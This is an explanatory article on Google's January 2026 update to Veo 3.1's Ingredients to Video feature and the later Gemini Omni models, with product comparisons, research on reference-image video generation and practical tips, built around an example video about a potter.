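# Veo 3.1's January 2026 update: vertical video from reference images, in Gemini and YouTube

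## What Google released in January 2026

Veo is a family of video generation models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. A user writes a description of a scene (the prompt), and can also add pictures, to get a short clip. Veo 3.1, the current version in January 2026, makes clips of four, six or eight seconds with speech, sound effects and background noise.

On 13 January 2026, Google updated Ingredients to Video, a Veo 3.1 feature that builds a clip from a prompt and up to three reference images. These images show the model what a person, object or place looks like. The update let the feature make vertical video for phone screens and brought it to YouTube for the first time. Google also promised livelier clips and characters who look the same from one clip to the next. Google has since launched another family of video models, Gemini Omni, and its *Video generation in the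 Gemini API* now recommends one of them as the default for developers.

Someone making a 32-second video about a potter for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos, might plan four eight-second clips and start with three reference images: a portrait of the potter, a photograph of her blue apron and a photograph of her workshop. The woman, apron and room should look the same in every clip.

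### How a video model turns noise into a clip

Veo 3, the direct predecessor of Veo 3.1, is a diffusion model, which makes videos by removing noise. To train one, engineers add random noise to a real video and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. They repeat this with an enormous number of clips and at every noise level, from light grain to pure static. The trained network can then start from static alone. It estimates the noise, and the software subtracts a little of it. Repeating these steps many times turns the static into a new video.

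Removing noise from raw pixels would be very slow. An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames, which at 1280 by 720 contain about 177 million pixels. Google's *Veo*, a technical report on Veo 3, describes the usual solution. Two autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress data and restore it, shrink the video and the sound into much smaller sets of numbers called latents. The software removes noise from the latents, then expands them into frames and a soundtrack.

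Veo 3 removes noise from the video and audio latents together. This lets the model match sound to picture, so that the slap of wet clay is heard as the potter's hand comes down. Google's *Veo* report on Veo 2 describes the same method for video without audio. Veo 3.1 very probably works the same way as Veo 3, because in the model card for Veo 3.1 Lite, a cheaper variant, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the architecture.

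The prompt guides what the static turns into. Google trained Veo 3 on captioned videos, so the network learned to remove noise using a description. Gemini models helped write the captions at several levels of detail. When a user generates a clip, the prompt takes the caption's place. Google's report doesn't describe how the prompt affects the network. In most published diffusion models, a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that the network uses in every round of noise removal. Many systems also use classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. More exaggeration makes the clip follow the prompt more closely but usually makes the results less varied.

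Each run normally starts from fresh static, so the same prompt gives a different clip every time. Developers can set a seed, a number that controls the random start, but this improves repeatability only slightly, according to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*. The variation hardly matters for a single clip, but the potter video needs four clips and so at least four runs, and a prompt that asks for "a woman in a blue apron" could produce a different woman in each. Reference images make her more likely to look the same across the clips.

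### Reference images and first frames

Veo can also take a picture as a first frame, which users easily confuse with a reference image. The video opens on that picture, and the model animates it from there. In one of Google's examples, the picture shows tiny surfers riding waves in a bathroom sink, and the camera pans across the sink.

A reference image doesn't determine any specific frame of the video. Google's example uses separate pictures of a dark-haired woman, a pink feather dress and heart-shaped sunglasses. The prompt describes the woman wearing the dress and sunglasses as she walks through a shallow lagoon, which isn't in any of the pictures.

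If the potter's portrait is the first frame, the clip has to open on that portrait, in the same pose and light, and the photographs of the apron and the workshop can't be used. If all three pictures are reference images, the clip can open on her hands at the wheel or on the workshop door as she comes in, but the person making the video has less control over exactly how the shot begins.

A developer replying to Duvnjak in *Veo 3.1 Reference Images*, a thread on Google's developer forum, found that reference images work only when the request contains neither a first frame nor a last one. Google's documentation also requires videos generated with reference images to be eight seconds long, which is why the potter video consists of eight-second clips.

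### The releases before the update

Google introduced the first Veo in 2024. *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3* (Van den Oord and Roman, 2024) announced Veo 2 on 16 December of that year. Veo 2 reached outside developers in April 2025, and its clips were silent.

Google presented Veo 3 in May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference. That July, *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Martins and Odoom, 2025) announced that developers could use the model and described it as Google's first video model with native audio, meaning that it generates sound along with the picture. In September, Google added options for vertical (9:16) video and 1080p, or "full HD", output to Veo 3.

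Google released Veo 3.1 on 15 October 2025. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) lists three new controls for developers: supplying up to three reference images, setting the first and last frames of a clip, and extending an existing clip from its final second. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025) describes Ingredients to Video as an existing capability in Flow, Google's web tool for making films, and announces the addition of sound to it.

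### The announcement of 13 January

Google published several posts that day. The main one was *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video*, by Ricky Wong, a product manager at Google DeepMind. Wong (2026) first wrote that even a short prompt should now give a dynamic clip, with richer dialogue and storytelling. Google also promised a "faster pace" in its notice for business customers, *Ingredients to Video in Veo 3.1 now supports portrait-sized clips* (2026). This can also be a drawback, because a short prompt leaves most decisions to the model, and a livelier model adds more movement and talk. Someone who wants a quiet eight-second clip of a bowl taking shape may have to specify that in the prompt.

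Wong also promised identity consistency, which means that a character keeps the same face, body and clothes within a clip and from one clip to the next. He called it "better than ever" and said that characters would look the same even as the setting changes. He said that users can also carry backgrounds and objects over from scene to scene, and that the model blends separate elements into one coherent picture. The potter video depends on all of this, because the potter's face, the blue of her apron and the arrangement of the shelves behind her have to stay the same across four runs.

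Wong also announced that Ingredients to Video could generate vertical 9:16 video directly, so users didn't have to crop horizontal video. Fortin (2026), in *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API*, told developers that the vertical mode gives faster results and better composition than cropping does.

The last item was upscaling to 1080p and 4K, in which a model enlarges a finished video and fills in plausible detail. Wong recommended 1080p for editing, and 4K for large screens and high-end productions.

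These changes went to a long list of products, but a footnote to Wong's post restricts the upscaling to three of them.

| Product | What it is | What the update brought | 1080p and 4K upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's AI assistant | Improved Ingredients to Video, vertical output | No |
| YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create | YouTube's short-video tools and its separate mobile editing app | Ingredients to Video for the first time | No |
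| Google Vids | Video editor for workplaces | Improved Ingredients to Video, vertical output | No |
| Flow | Web tool for making films | Improved Ingredients to Video, vertical output | Yes |
| Gemini API | Access to Google's models for programmers | Improved Ingredients to Video, vertical output | Yes |
| Vertex AI | Google's cloud platform for companies | Improved Ingredients to Video, vertical output | Yes |

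At launch, the YouTube app could not generate 4K video. Anyone who wanted the potter clips in 4K had to generate them in Flow or through one of the two developer services, then upload them. Wong also noted that Google's tools put SynthID, an invisible watermark, into the videos they generate.

### What was new, and what only looked new

Some press reports overstated the update. PetaPixel's *Google Veo 3.1 Updates Promise Even More Realistic AI-Generated Video* presented making videos from reference images as a new feature, although Veo 3.1 had done this since October. Android Authority's *Google updates Veo so videos finally fit phone screens* (2026) treated Veo 3.1 itself as new. It also said that the model keeps subjects centred in the vertical frame, which neither Wong nor Fortin promised.

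Developers had also been able to make vertical video since September 2025, by giving Veo 3 a text prompt and choosing 9:16. But they could not combine 9:16 with reference images through the Gemini API. Duvnjak wanted product photographs to appear in vertical videos, copied the code from Google's documentation, and got an error message that his use case "is currently not supported". Alisa Fortin, the product manager who later wrote the January post for developers, replied that reference images worked only in 16:9 for the moment and that 9:16 would come "very soon". Another developer then asked for a date, because the missing feature was delaying a project.

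Until January, someone making videos of the potter could generate a vertical clip from a text prompt, which filled the phone screen but showed a different potter each time. A clip made from the three reference images showed the right potter but was wide, so the maker had to crop its sides. The update lets the maker generate vertical clips from the reference images. For short vertical videos, this is the most useful thing Google shipped that day.

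Ingredients to Video was also new to YouTube. Shorts already offered video generation with a fast version of Veo 3, which ran at a low resolution of 480p (YouTube, 2025). PPC Land, a marketing news site, quoted YouTube's suggestion that creators upload a photo of themselves, an object and a background, almost the same set of pictures as the potter's. Google Vids had gained Ingredients to Video only in December 2025, and it gained the vertical format in January.

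The January update added 4K output. Veo 3 had offered 1080p since September, but only for wide video, according to Google's table of model features. Google's change log for the Gemini API lists both 4K output and "more support for portrait videos in all resolutions" under 13 January. This is consistent with Fortin's phrase "new 4K and improved 1080p".

### Which claims came with measurements

Users can check several of the January claims without a study. They can choose 9:16, add three reference images and see whether the video comes back vertical. They can also test the 4K setting and the new button in YouTube.

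Wong and Fortin gave no figures to support the claims of livelier clips, steadier characters and more coherent backgrounds, and Fortin gave no timings for the "faster results". They relied on demonstration clips, which Google chose. These clips show that the model produced such results at least once, but the person making the potter video needs to know how often four clips in a row will show the same woman.

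Google tested Ingredients to Video in October 2025. Google DeepMind reports on its Veo product page that human raters compared Veo's clips side by side with those of rival models on 364 examples, each with a prompt and one to three reference images. The raters saw only one video per example from each model, which strengthens the test because nobody could pick the best of many attempts. Google claims that Veo led in overall preference and visual quality.

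That result offers only weak support for the January claims. The test took place three months before the update, and every comparison used wide video at 1280 by 720 pixels. Google built the benchmark. Veo's clips lasted eight seconds and its rivals' lasted ten. Raters heard sound only when they judged overall preference and the rival model could also produce it. Google reports no score for whether a character's face stayed the same. It claims the lead in prompt alignment (how closely a clip follows its instructions) for extension and for first and last frames, but makes no such claim for Ingredients to Video.

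Even a new, vertical version of that test would not check Wong's "better than ever" claim, because it would again compare Veo with its rivals rather than with its own earlier versions. To check the claim, someone would have to run the same prompts and reference images through the October and January versions and count how often the character stays the same.

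## Choosing an app and a model

In January 2026, every product on Google's list used Veo 3.1 for Ingredients to Video, so the choice of app didn't affect the model. Google has since put its newer Gemini Omni models into all of those products, and developers can still choose Veo 3.1. Someone starting the potter video in December 2026 should look at the model first, because it determines how long each clip can be, how many reference images each clip can use and how easy it is to fix a mistake.

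### Editing by conversation

Google launched the first Omni model, Omni Flash, on 19 May 2026 in the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube Shorts. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* promised users could combine text, images, audio and video in one request, then edit the result through conversation. According to Android Authority's *Google's newest Gemini Omni model* (2026), Omni builds on Veo.

Suppose the potter's apron comes out green instead of blue in the third clip. With Veo's Ingredients to Video, the usual remedy is to change the prompt and generate the clip again from new random noise. This may fix the apron, but the potter's movements, the camera and the light will probably change too. With Omni, the user types "make the apron blue", and the model starts from the existing clip. In the Gemini API, the developer includes the earlier request's identifier in the new request, which gives the model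 access to that video.

Users can also remove or replace objects and characters, move the camera or alter the scene, according to Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*. They can upload and edit their own videos too, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and some US states. A maker in London can therefore correct a clip that Omni generated in the Gemini app, but can't upload phone footage of a real potter for editing.

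Omni also seems to plan before it generates a video, first working out what the request means, as Google's language models do. Google's developer guide, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, shows the format of a typical response, with a "thought" step between the user's request and the finished video.

### Three versions between May and November

Google has released three versions of Omni Flash. All of them allow editing by conversation.

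| Version | Launch | Clip length | Extension of a clip | First and last frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni Flash | 19 May 2026 in apps, 30 June in the Gemini API | Up to 10 seconds | No | No |
| Omni 1.1 Flash | 27 August 2026 | Up to 10 seconds | To 40 seconds in total | Yes |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | 5 November 2026 | Up to 15 seconds | To 30 seconds in total | Yes |

The entries for the first version describe the API preview, which made clips of three to ten seconds.

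Omni 1.1 brought the largest change for anyone building a longer story. According to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, earlier models used only the final second of a clip to extend it, while Omni 1.1 uses up to ten seconds. If the potter turns to her shelves at the end of a clip, the final second shows only the back of her head, but the earlier footage also shows her face, which should make it easier for Omni 1.1 to show the same woman when she turns round again.

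Omni 1.1 also accepts short videos as references, each up to three seconds long. In Google's example, the model takes dances from three videos of people and transfers them to a cartoon dog, an octopus and a bear. The person making the potter video could use this to show how hands move on wet clay, which is hard to describe in a prompt or show in a photograph.

The main improvement in Omni 1.2 is longer clips. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second generation and editing, stronger consistency and a lower price. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that users can choose any whole number of seconds from three to 15. The 32-second potter video needs four clips with Omni 1.1, which has a ten-second limit, but only three with Omni 1.2, so there is one less chance for the potter's face to change.

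Google offered turn-by-turn editing before Omni 1.2, although Oberoi also presented it as an advance in that version. When Omni Flash reached Google Vids in July, Luk (2026) described step-by-step changes that don't require starting again in *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates*. Omni 1.2 may be better at leaving the rest of the clip unchanged. Oberoi repeats Google's promises about this and about steadier characters, but gives no measurements.

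Developers could extend an Omni 1.1 clip to 40 seconds, but the limit for Omni 1.2 is 30, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. Since 3 December, Google has redirected API requests for Omni 1.1 to Omni 1.2. In November, a developer could have made the whole 32-second potter video by repeatedly extending one clip. Now they have to cut two seconds or join separate clips.

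### How many reference images Omni takes

Google's pages give different numbers of images and videos for different products. The Gemini app accepts five images and one video. On Google Cloud, Omni 1.1 accepts ten images and three videos, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*. For Omni 1.2 in the Gemini API, Google promises better consistency "across up to 6 reference images". Six could be a strict limit, or just the largest number for which Google promises better consistency.

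The potter video needs only three images, which is below all of these limits, so the maker could add a side view of the potter or a picture of the finished bowl.

It is less clear whether Omni accepts audio. Google's launch post and the developer guide that makes Omni the default both list it as an input, but *Gemini Omni Flash*, the API's specifications page for version 1.1, lists only text, images and video. A developer who wants the potter to speak in a particular recorded voice should test this before planning a video around it.

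### What each product offers in December 2026

The table leaves out YouTube's own tools, which have different limits. It uses Veo 3.1 figures from January where Google gave no figure for an app in its August announcement of Omni 1.1.

| Product | Who can use it | Current model | Reference images | Vertical clips from reference images | Highest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Adults with a Google AI subscription | Omni 1.2 for Ultra subscribers, Omni 1.1 for others | 5 | Yes | Not stated on Google's help page |
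| Flow | Free users and subscribers | Omni 1.2 | 3 with Veo 3.1, no figure for Omni | Yes with Veo 3.1, very probably with Omni | 4K with Veo 3.1, no figure for Omni |
| Google Vids | Anyone with a personal or Workspace account | Omni 1.2, at least for 15-second clips | 3 with Veo 3.1, no figure for Omni | Google's pages conflict | 1080p |
| Gemini API | Programmers | Omni 1.2 or Veo 3.1 | 6 with Omni 1.2, 3 with Veo 3.1 | Yes | 4K |
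| Vertex AI, now part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Google Cloud customers | Omni 1.2 or Veo 3.1 | 10 with Omni 1.1, 3 with Veo 3.1 | Yes | 4K |

The 4K figures for Omni come from version 1.1. Google's release notes for Omni 1.2 don't mention resolution.

Google's *Gemini Omni* product page describes Omni 1.1 Flash as a model "that will now replace the previous Google Gemini Veo 3.1 model". The Gemini app's help page tells users to make videos with Omni and doesn't offer Veo as an alternative. Instructions from January for using Ingredients to Video in the app are therefore out of date, though users still upload pictures and describe the scene. Users can choose the shape of the video before they generate it, and a clip made from an uploaded picture takes the shape of that picture.

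Paying users don't always get the newest model. In the Gemini app, Google reserves Omni 1.2's 15-second clips for subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan. But Oberoi reports that Google is bringing the model to free users in Flow and offering 15-second clips in Vids at no extra cost. Someone with a cheaper subscription can therefore get longer clips by switching from the Gemini app to a free product. Oberoi warns that Google hasn't said whether free Flow users get all of Omni 1.2's features.

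Google Vids changed the most during the year. In June it still ran on Veo, and users could extend an eight-second clip by another eight seconds and generate several clips at once (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Vids is making it easier to create longer clips with Veo*). Google added Omni in July for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and Workspace business customers. *Introducing Gemini Omni Flash in Google Vids* (Luk, 2026) suggested using it to repair phone footage with bad lighting or a messy background. In September, Google opened Omni in Vids to everyone with a Google account, using a version called Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite with 1080p output (McNeal, 2026, *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids*).

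### Vertical clips in Google Vids

On 13 January, Google told business customers that they could now make portrait clips with Ingredients to Video in Vids. The company's Workspace account repeated this on social media, saying the feature was "rolling out now", according to The Tech Outlook's *Google releases improvements, native vertical outputs and more for Veo 3.1*. But in June 2026, Google still warned on its Vids help page that "Videos with ingredients can only use Landscape (16:9) aspect ratio." According to the same page, vertical video was available for clips made from a text prompt or a single animated image.

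Google most likely forgot to update the warning. An archived copy of the page from December 2025, *Use AI to generate video clips in Google Vids*, contains the same sentence, so Google wrote it before the January update, when it was presumably correct. Two separate announcements then contradicted it, though neither rules out that the rollout was delayed or reached only some accounts.

The dispute matters less now, because the warning appears in instructions for Veo 3.1 and Vids has since moved to Omni. Omni can make 9:16 video in the API and on Google Cloud. Vids seems unlikely to block vertical video only when a user adds reference images, but Google's announcements of Omni in Vids don't mention vertical video. Anyone who plans to make the potter video in Vids should generate one vertical clip from the three pictures before writing the other prompts. This test has been free since September.

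Google also states on the June help page that generated images and videos "are for use only within Vids". Anyone who wants to cut the potter clips in another program should check whether this still applies.

### Whether developers still need Veo 3.1

In its guide to video generation, Google tells developers to use Omni Flash by default. It recommends Veo 3.1 for extending scenes, controlling the last frame and working with older software already built around Veo.

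Much of this advice is out of date. It fits the Omni preview of 30 June, which could not extend a clip or aim for a chosen last frame. Omni 1.1 added both features on 27 August, according to Google's release notes for the Gemini API, but the guide's wording did not change. A developer who wants the potter video to end on a particular photograph of a finished bowl can now use Omni. With Omni 1.2, a clip with set first and last frames can be three to ten seconds long.

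Veo 3.1 is still better for very long extensions. According to Google's guide to Veo 3.1 in the Gemini API, developers can extend a clip by seven seconds up to 20 times, so an eight-second clip can grow to 148 seconds. Omni 1.2 is limited to 30 seconds. But Veo uses only the last second of the clip for each extension, so small changes in the potter's face or workshop can build up. For a 32-second Short, the extra length is useful only if the maker wants one continuous shot.

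A company with a working Veo system might reasonably put off switching to Omni. Developers reach Omni through Google's Interactions API, which keeps track of a conversation over several requests, while Google's guide describes Veo as working through a different interface. Switching means rewriting the code that sends requests and reads results, and testing the prompts again, since a prompt that gives a good clip in Veo may give a different one in Omni.

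Veo's versions have lasted longer than Omni's, an advantage Google's guide leaves out. Google released Omni 1.1 in August and began sending its API traffic to Omni 1.2 just over three months later. Automatic routing keeps a developer's software running, but the same request now goes to a different model. That could be a problem for someone who has made two of the potter clips with one version and needs two more that match. In most other cases, the newer model will probably be an improvement, and developers get it automatically.

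Veo also has a small advantage for people who want to choose the best of several attempts. On Google Cloud, users can request up to four videos at a time from Veo 3.1 Lite, while Google's page for Omni 1.1 lists one result per request. Developers can send the Omni request several times to get more results.

Google justifies making Omni the default by claiming better coherence and character consistency, but the guide gives no figures. Omni also takes more reference images, makes longer clips and allows editing by conversation. These are firmer reasons for developers to choose it for new work, because they can check them themselves.

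### How long Veo 3.1 will last

Google has retired the older Veo models. On 15 June 2026, it announced in its API release notes that Veo 2, Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast would shut down on 30 June. Google Cloud lists the same retirement date for Veo 3 Fast. Google told affected developers to switch to Veo 3.1.

The API release notes of 1 December 2026 announce more retirements, but none involve video. The models being retired, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are all general-purpose. Veo 3.1 remains available, and in November Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page still listed Veo among the lab's specialized models.

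Veo 3.1's status depends on where a developer uses it. On Google Cloud, Veo 3.1 and its faster version have been generally available since 17 November 2025, according to Google's *Veo 3.1*. This means Google considers them ready for regular commercial use. In its June notice, Google still called Veo 3.1 a preview in the Gemini API, a status that usually comes with fewer guarantees. In April 2026, Google removed several preview versions of its video models from Google Cloud and told customers to move to the generally available ones.

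Veo 3 Fast lasted 11 months on Google Cloud after becoming generally available, and Veo 3.1 has already been there for more than a year. Google now recommends Omni for new projects, so Veo 3.1 will probably be retired too, although neither the June nor the December notice gives a date. Google sets retirement dates separately for Google Cloud and the Gemini API, and a model can stay in the API after leaving Google Cloud, so developers who use Veo 3.1 should check both.

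### Which to choose

A casual creator who already pays for a Google AI subscription should start with the Gemini app. It takes all three of the potter's pictures, accepts corrections in plain language and has a button for sharing the result on YouTube. Someone without a subscription should try Flow or Google Vids. If the vertical test clip works in Vids, its built-in editor is an advantage for joining the clips.

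Flow, which Google designed for making films, suits editors who want to choose among many attempts and control how the clips fit together. Omni 1.2 is available there without an Ultra subscription. Editors who need the finished video in 4K should first check that Flow offers it for Omni clips, since Google's January promise of 4K applied to Veo. Some editors may not need a Google app, because Adobe has built Omni Flash into Firefly, its set of AI tools, and the video company Runway also offers the model.

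A developer starting a new project should use Omni 1.2 through the Gemini API, or through Google Cloud if the company already uses it. Veo 3.1 makes sense for existing software that works well, or for a continuous shot longer than 30 seconds. A developer who chooses Veo for a commercial product should use the generally available version on Google Cloud and keep the model's name in a setting that is easy to change.

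## Preparing the reference images

The maker of the potter video uploads the same three pictures for all four clips, so a flaw in one picture can spoil every clip. Google hasn't explained in detail how Veo uses reference images, and Wong's January post only lists what users can do with them. Several research groups have published methods for the same task, which they call subject-to-video generation. Veo may differ in the details, but these papers help explain why some pictures work better than others.

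### How a picture guides the video

Google says that a Veo request takes between 11 seconds and six minutes, so it almost certainly doesn't retrain the model on pictures of each new person. Retraining can teach a video model a new face, but it is slow, and users have to repeat it for every person.

*Phantom* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that accepts pictures of new subjects without retraining. Two networks convert each picture into numbers. An autoencoder, the type of network that also compresses the video, captures fine detail. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, captures the general content. The model places the autoencoder's numbers beside the noisy video and CLIP's numbers beside the prompt.

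At each step of noise removal, the model uses attention, a calculation that updates each patch of the video with information from other patches, the prompt and the reference images. A patch that is becoming the potter's cheek can be updated with detail from the cheek in her portrait. The portrait isn't part of the finished video.

Liu and colleagues removed the networks one at a time to see what each contributed. Removing the autoencoder lowered a score for how closely the subject matched its reference from 0.523 to 0.302, while removing CLIP lowered it only to 0.519. Faces made with CLIP alone looked smooth but less like the person. Most of the likeness therefore came from fine detail, which a blurred or heavily compressed picture doesn't contain.

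Phantom's software applies classifier-free guidance to the pictures as well as the prompt. At each step it makes one estimate with neither, one with the pictures alone and one with both, then combines them:

estimate = neither + 3 × (pictures − neither) + 7.5 × (both − pictures)

Raising the first number above 3 would make the clip follow the pictures more closely, and raising the second above 7.5 would make it follow the prompt more closely. The balance is hard to get right. *Aura* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to produce stiff poses and copied backgrounds when the pictures have a strong influence, and that the subject's appearance drifts when the influence is weak. Google's API has no setting for this balance, so Veo users can change it only through their pictures and prompt.

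VACE and SkyReels-A2, two other systems from 2025, use related methods to bring in the reference images. According to *Kaleido* (Zhang, Teng and colleagues, 2025), VACE uses an extra network, which requires more computation. According to *Phantom-Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), SkyReels-A2 places the images beside the noisy video and also adds a separate attention step for them.

Many systems from 2026 keep this basic design and add ways to tell the pictures apart. *MSR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns each picture into a still clip of 25 frames, encodes it separately and attaches a number to it. Aura instead labels each picture as a person, an object or a scene.

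### Why the model may copy the picture

The most common fault, which researchers call "copy-paste", is that the subject keeps the pose, expression or background of the reference image, whatever the prompt says. Chen and colleagues show an example from Kling, a commercial video generator. The prompt asked for a man boxing in a ring, but the clip reproduced the man from the picture and left out the ring.

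The fault comes from training, which requires videos paired with reference images. The easiest way to make these images is to cut the subject out of a frame of the same video. The image then already has the right pose and lighting, so the model can reduce its errors by copying it. *Identity-Consistent Video Generation under Large Facial-Angle Variations*, a paper from March 2026, calls this shortcut learning.

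The usual remedy is to pair a picture with a video from a different setting, which makes copying less useful. Chen and colleagues searched 53 million video clips and three billion images to build about a million such pairs. They rejected pictures that were too similar to the video or seemed to show someone else.

They then trained the same model on different kinds of pairs and tested it on 100 cases. The score for following the prompt rose from 2.07 with ordinary pairs to 3.83 with the new ones. Six people compared the results and preferred the new version 76% of the time. One measure of likeness fell from 0.478 to 0.416, but another rose from 2.48 to 3.04. The fall isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a model can easily score well on likeness by copying its reference.

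Later researchers adopted the same approach. *RefAlign* (2026) describes training on 200,000 ordinary pairs and then on 160,000 pairs from Phantom-Data. *A Comprehensive Ecosystem for Open-Domain Customized Video Generation* (2026) calls this kind of training the most effective remedy and reports that randomly resizing, rotating and shifting the pictures also helps. Google hasn't said how it pairs pictures with videos for Veo.

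Busy backgrounds make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues found that models often carry parts of a complex background into the video. They erased the backgrounds from their training pictures so their model would learn to take the setting from the prompt. In their tests, VACE and SkyReels-A2 were the worst of six systems at keeping the reference image's background out of the video.

### Why subjects blend

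A model given several pictures has to match each one to the right words in the prompt. *MultiBinder* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models don't firmly link pictures to words, so features of one subject can end up on another.

In one example, the prompt and pictures called for two men, one in white and one in blue. Kling 1.6 and VACE gave the man in blue some features of the man in white, and Phantom merged them into one person. Models also blended a teapot with a cup and a cat with a dog. A pottery workshop is full of objects that look alike, so a reference image of one bowl could change how every pot on the shelves looks.

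MultiBinder links each phrase to its picture before video generation begins. It scored 74% on the researchers' own measure of keeping subjects separate, compared with 69.5% for Kling 1.6. The comparison doesn't show that MultiBinder beats current commercial models, because Kling had reached version 3.0 by June 2026.

Labels on the pictures don't fully solve the problem either. In MSR, two characters of the same gender in similar short jackets could still swap clothes, even when the jackets were different colours. Li and colleagues didn't count how often this happened.

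Describing each subject distinctly helps. Liu and colleagues changed the prompt "A family of three is having a meal at the table" to describe each person separately, for example as a young girl in white. With distinct descriptions in both training and prompts, the success rate for several subjects rose from 65% to 95%. Of these two, Veo users control only the prompts, and better prompts alone would probably help less.

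### Why a face changes when it turns

A front-facing portrait doesn't show the shape of the nose in profile or the hair behind the ear. When the potter turns to her shelves, the model has to invent these details. *HarmoView* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two typical faults. The model may make up a profile that doesn't belong to the person, or stretch features from the front view onto the side of the head. The second fault can produce a bland, average face.

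Their remedy is to supply side views. In a test with 100 scenes and 52 people, their model scored 54.4 for facial likeness with only a front view and 57.9 with several views. The gain is modest, but it may understate the benefit of side views because the score favours faces that look towards the camera. Wan 2.7, a commercial model, had the highest facial likeness at 61.1 but also the least movement of any model in the test, so its lead may come partly from showing fewer difficult angles.

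Google Workspace's *Use “Ingredients to Video” from Veo 3.1 to create clips from images* (2025) says that a character's face "remains identical" even when expressions and camera angles change. A single front view can't guarantee this. If the potter has to turn in the video, it is worth making one of the three reference images a side view.

### Google's rules for developers

In the Gemini API, a developer marks each reference image as an "asset", meaning something whose appearance the video should preserve. Veo 3.1 accepts up to three reference images, and any clip it makes from them is eight seconds long.

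Google also limits which people can appear. With reference images, the setting for generating people must be "allow_adult", so the potter's apprentice can't be a child. For prompts without pictures, the setting is normally "allow_all", but it must be "allow_adult" in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. Uploaded photographs also go through Google's safety filters, and pictures of real people raise questions of consent.

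Google's table of settings lists reference images as unavailable in Veo 3.1 Lite, although its other rows give rules for using them with that model. Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast are safer choices for developers because both clearly support reference images.

An experimental version of Veo 2 accepted one "style" image and applied its artistic style to the video, according to Google Cloud's *Use reference images to guide video generation*. Google's examples for Veo 3.1 use only asset images, so anyone who wants the potter video to look like a watercolour should ask for that in the prompt.

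### The dress and sunglasses example

Google's example shows what to put in the reference images and what to put in the prompt. It uses three images, of a woman, a feathered dress and heart-shaped sunglasses, which Google made with Nano Banana, its image generation model.

The developer marks the three pictures as assets and sends them with one prompt. The prompt describes each subject in almost the same words that Google uses for its picture, including "dark hair and warm brown eyes" and "whimsical pink, heart-shaped sunglasses", and doesn't use picture numbers or file names. It also describes the woman as wearing the dress and the sunglasses. This gives the model a clear phrase to match with each picture and shows how the three belong together.

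The prompt supplies everything else, including the lagoon and a camera that pulls back until the train of the dress floats into view. The example is fairly easy for the model because the three subjects look nothing like each other and the woman doesn't have to turn around. Google shows one finished clip and doesn't say how many attempts it took.

The code for this example doesn't set an aspect ratio, so the video is wide. A developer who copies it for the potter has to add the 9:16 setting. A reference image can have a different aspect ratio from the video, but the mismatch affects the framing.

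### Whether users can mix subjects

The same guide tells users to provide up to three images of "a single person, character, or product". Read strictly, this would rule out Google's example and another example in the guide, in which an angler fish wears a princess costume from a second picture.

The wording is probably left over from an older model. Google Cloud's guide to Veo 2 contained it in 2025, and its *Generate videos from references* repeats it for the current version of Veo. Google's announcements describe much broader uses. Wong invited users to combine characters, objects, textures and backgrounds, and Google Workspace suggested a clip that cuts from a woman holding a mug to the company's packaging.

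Combining one person with clothes, objects and a setting is therefore an intended use, and the potter's three pictures fit it. None of these examples combines two people from separate pictures, a task the research systems often fail at. If the potter had an adult apprentice, it would be safer to show the two of them in separate clips.

The "single person" wording also suggests using the three reference images to show the same person from the front and both sides.

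### What makes a good reference image

A maker should use only as many pictures as the video needs. Liu and colleagues warn that results can become unstable with more subjects, and the model can confuse each extra picture with the others. The potter's tea mug, for example, doesn't need a picture if it can look different in each clip.

Each picture should show one subject, without distractions. Runway's *Reference media guidelines*, written for its own video models, also recommend high resolution and even, neutral light, because hard shadows and tints can carry over into the result. A plain background reduces the risk that parts of it will appear in the video.

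The subject should be complete and easy to see. When choosing training pictures, Chen and colleagues kept subjects that filled 4% to 90% of the frame and removed any that were cropped or too vague to identify. Veo's training pictures may have been different, but a complete subject that fills much of the frame is a sensible choice for any model.

A portrait should be sharp and show the face from the front, with no hair or hands covering it. Zhou and colleagues report that many systems do much worse with blurred, partly hidden or turned faces. A relaxed expression is safest, since a broad smile may stay on the potter's face while she concentrates on the wheel.

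### Making the pictures with Nano Banana

Wong recommended making ingredient images with Nano Banana Pro, a version of Google's image model in the Gemini app and Flow. This lets the maker control the background and light before generating any video.

*A spooky day in the life*, a post on one of Google's forums, shows the method with a dog named Remy. The author used Nano Banana to make pictures of Remy in costume against a neutral background, so that no unwanted room would appear in the video. Separate pictures showed the office settings without the dog.

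A suitable image prompt for an invented potter would be: "A photograph of a woman in her fifties with short grey hair and a plain white T-shirt, seen from the front and from the waist up, in soft, even light against a plain light-grey background." The maker can then upload the result and ask for the same woman in profile, with the same clothes and light.

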